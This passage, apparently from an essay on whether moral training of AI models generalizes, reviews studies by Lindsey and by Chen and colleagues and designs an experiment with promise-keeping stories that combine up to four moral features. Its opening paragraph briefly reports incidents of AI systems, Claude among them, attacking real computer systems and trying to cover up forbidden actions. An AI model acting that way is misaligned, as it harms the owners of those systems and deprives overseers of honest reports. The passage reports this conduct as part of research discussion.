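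Lindsey is less optimistic about such training in general. He writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. But in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on larger models.

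These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues tested a fairly narrow kind of generalization, checking whether a model that had become less deceptive in one test was also less deceptive in another. Lindsey describes attempts to change a model's character as a whole. Kutasov and colleagues found that training carried over in some cases and not in others, depending on the training data. So there is no general answer to whether moral training carries over, and success or failure in one setting is a poor guide to the next. None of this work varied how many moral considerations a case contained.

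### From few features to many

A direct test of premise 4 would train a learner on moral cases with few relevant features and then give it cases with more. The comparison of Delphi's two training sets comes closest, but a cleaner experiment is possible.

The researchers would choose ten features that can all occur in one story about whether to keep a promise. For instance, one feature could be that someone threatened the promiser, another that keeping the promise would hurt a third person, and another that the person who received the promise has already relied on it. Ten features give 56 combinations with at most two present, 120 with exactly three and 210 with exactly four. Writers would turn each combination into twenty stories about different people and places. They would pad the simpler stories with irrelevant details so that a learner couldn't tell the groups apart by length.

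A hundred people would then rate each combination on a scale from −10 (clearly wrong to keep the promise) to 10 (clearly right). A simple verdict of right or wrong would not be enough, as the borrowed book example showed.

The people's ratings alone could give part of the answer, without training a model. If three features together have no effect beyond those of the single features and pairs, the simpler stories should predict the rating of a story that contains all three. The predicted rating is the sum of the ratings for the three pairs, minus the sum for the three single features, plus the rating for the story with none. If each average rating has a random error of about 0.3, this prediction will have an error of about 0.8. For four features the error grows to about 1.7, so the three-feature stories give a more precise test. Differences between actual and predicted ratings that are much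 larger than these errors would be evidence of new interactions.

Next, the researchers would train one model on stories with at most two features, keeping back a few stories about each combination. They would train a second model on the same number of stories with up to four features, leaving out half of the three- and four-feature combinations. Both models would then face three tests:

1. the unused stories with at most two features, where only the wording is new;
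2. stories with three features, in combinations that neither model has seen;
3. stories with four features, again in combinations that neither has seen.

The second model shows how well a learner can do when its training includes complicated cases. If both models do well on the wording test, the results of the other two can be read as follows:

| Trained on up to two features | Trained on up to four features | Likely explanation |
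|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does well | Simple cases reveal how the features combine |
| Does badly | Does well | There is a pattern, but simple cases don't reveal it |
| Does badly | Does badly | There is no pattern that this learner could find |

Someone who thinks that holism is no obstacle to learning expects the first result, even if some features reverse direction in the two-feature stories. A defender of premise 4 expects the second or the third. The third result fits best with Dancy's view that reasons have an open-ended range of roles, although a weak learner could also produce it. The researchers should also report separate scores for stories in which some feature changes its role, because a rule that did fairly well on average in the Moral Machine data was badly wrong about people and animals.

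A language model has already read many stories in pretraining in which moral considerations conflict, so it might do well on the four-feature stories without having learnt anything from the simple ones. The researchers could measure how much each model improved over its performance before the moral training. They could also repeat the experiment with the rules of an imaginary society, using meaningless names for the features, as Yuan and colleagues did for their operations on strings. A program would supply the right answers under three versions of the rules. In the first, the features would simply add up. In the second, some would reverse their effect in pairs, and in the third, a new effect would appear only when three were present. If a model failed even on the first version, its failure on real moral stories would be no evidence for premise 4.

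More features don't always make a case more contested. People might agree about many of the four-feature stories and disagree about some with only two. The researchers could use the ratings to identify the stories that divide people and score the models separately on those. For these stories, though, the average rating isn't a right answer, and a model that predicted it perfectly would only have learnt how people disagree.
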